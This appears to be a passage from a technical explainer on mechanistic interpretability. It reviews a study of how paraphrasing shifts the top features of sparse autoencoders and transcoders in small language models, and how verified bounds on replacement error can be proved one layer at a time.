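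These experiments show that good agreement on familiar data doesn't guarantee good agreement elsewhere. They don't give a general estimate of the gap, because the models were small and the team simplified one component at a time. Including unfamiliar data when fitting the simplification might reduce the gap, but important but weakly represented features could still be lost.

### Feature changes under paraphrase

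Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five language models. They looked for the largest change, rather than the average change, that paraphrasing a text can cause in a replacement's 20 most active features. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, a medium one replaces every content word before the word under study, and a major one rewrites the sentence.

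The table shows the overlap between the original top 20 features and the top 20 after the most damaging change they found. Overlap here is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in both lists. If 10 of the 20 stay the same, it is 10/30, or 0.33. The figures are averages over layers:

| Model | Replacement | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
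| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

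These changes could mislead an auditor who relies on feature labels. In one example, a request to culture a sample activated features related to cell biology and mould. After a change within the range for minor paraphrases, all of these features dropped out of the top eight.

The most damaging change may not correspond to a real sentence. For each text, Ladner and Althoff recorded the internal vectors that its paraphrases produced, then drew a box around them, from the lowest to the highest value of each coordinate. They searched the whole box, including combinations of values that no paraphrase produced, so the actual paraphrases may preserve more features than the table suggests. But the search can miss worse points in the box, so the figures are only upper limits on the worst-case overlap there.

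### Verified bounds for one layer at a time

Stable features would not be enough to make a replacement trustworthy. A replacement that always activated the same 20 features would have a perfect overlap, whatever the language model was doing. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the difference between the replacement and the part of the model it imitates. For a transcoder TC and a box H, they look for the smallest δ they can prove such that

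|MLP(h) − TC(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for every h in H

For an autoencoder, the difference is between the residual stream and its reconstruction. In both cases, δ is a proved bound on the transfer gap g for one layer.

The proof uses bound propagation. Like ReluDiff, it avoids bounding the two outputs separately, so whatever the networks have in common can cancel.

In GPT-2, the proved bound for the autoencoder at layer 1 was typically below 1, similar to how much the model's own residual stream changed over the same inputs. The bounds were much larger in later layers, where the search also found larger actual differences, so looser proofs don't explain all of the increase. For the autoencoder at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the search found a median difference of 0.055 under minor paraphrases, and the median proved bound was 0.225, so the typical worst case lies between these figures.

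Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with an added penalty on the size of the possible error over a whole box. This reduced the proved bound by about 90%. It also cut the average number of active features from 74 to 14, which made the explanations simpler.

The remaining gap is large. In a comparison of training settings, the retrained autoencoder had a median bound of about 50, even though the boxes typically extended only 0.69 from their centres. Retraining also makes the autoencoder less accurate on the original input, though more predictable further away. For boxes that stay close to the original text, extending just 0.01 in each direction, it raised the median bound from 11 to 30, but for boxes extending 0.1 it lowered the bound from 320 to 95.

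The proofs also show that a feature must stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value anywhere in the box. Even after retraining, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features met this condition.

That result alone doesn't show that the autoencoder caused it. GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token for 21% of the minor paraphrases, so a faithful replacement should sometimes change its features too. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number mainly to the language model's fragility. This is plausible, but with a bound of around 50, the autoencoder could still cause some of the changes. The boxes could be another cause, because they include internal vectors that no paraphrase produces.

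### From separate layers to the whole model

None of these proofs covers a complete language model. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's box from recorded samples, so an untested paraphrase could produce a vector outside the box, where the bound does not apply. To connect the layers, they would have to prove that every possible output of one layer falls inside the next layer's box. A proof that starts with all the allowed wordings of a sentence would then extend through the entire model.

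The current boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Larger boxes would contain more possible outputs but loosen the bounds at that layer, and they might require larger boxes in every later layer. The researchers suggest spending more computing time on the proofs, or retraining parts of the language model to make its responses less variable. After retraining, the guarantee would apply to the altered model, as with the certified transformers that omit part of layer normalization.

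The proofs also have to pass through the attention layers, where existing methods often give bounds too loose to be useful. Ladner and Althoff leave attention out of the replacement on the grounds that people can read off which tokens each head attends to. In the "Aunt Sally" example, this would show the link to "Sally" but not the reason for it. Even if the proofs could connect the layers, the result would bound how well the replacement imitates the MLPs, and the attention pattern would still need a separate explanation.
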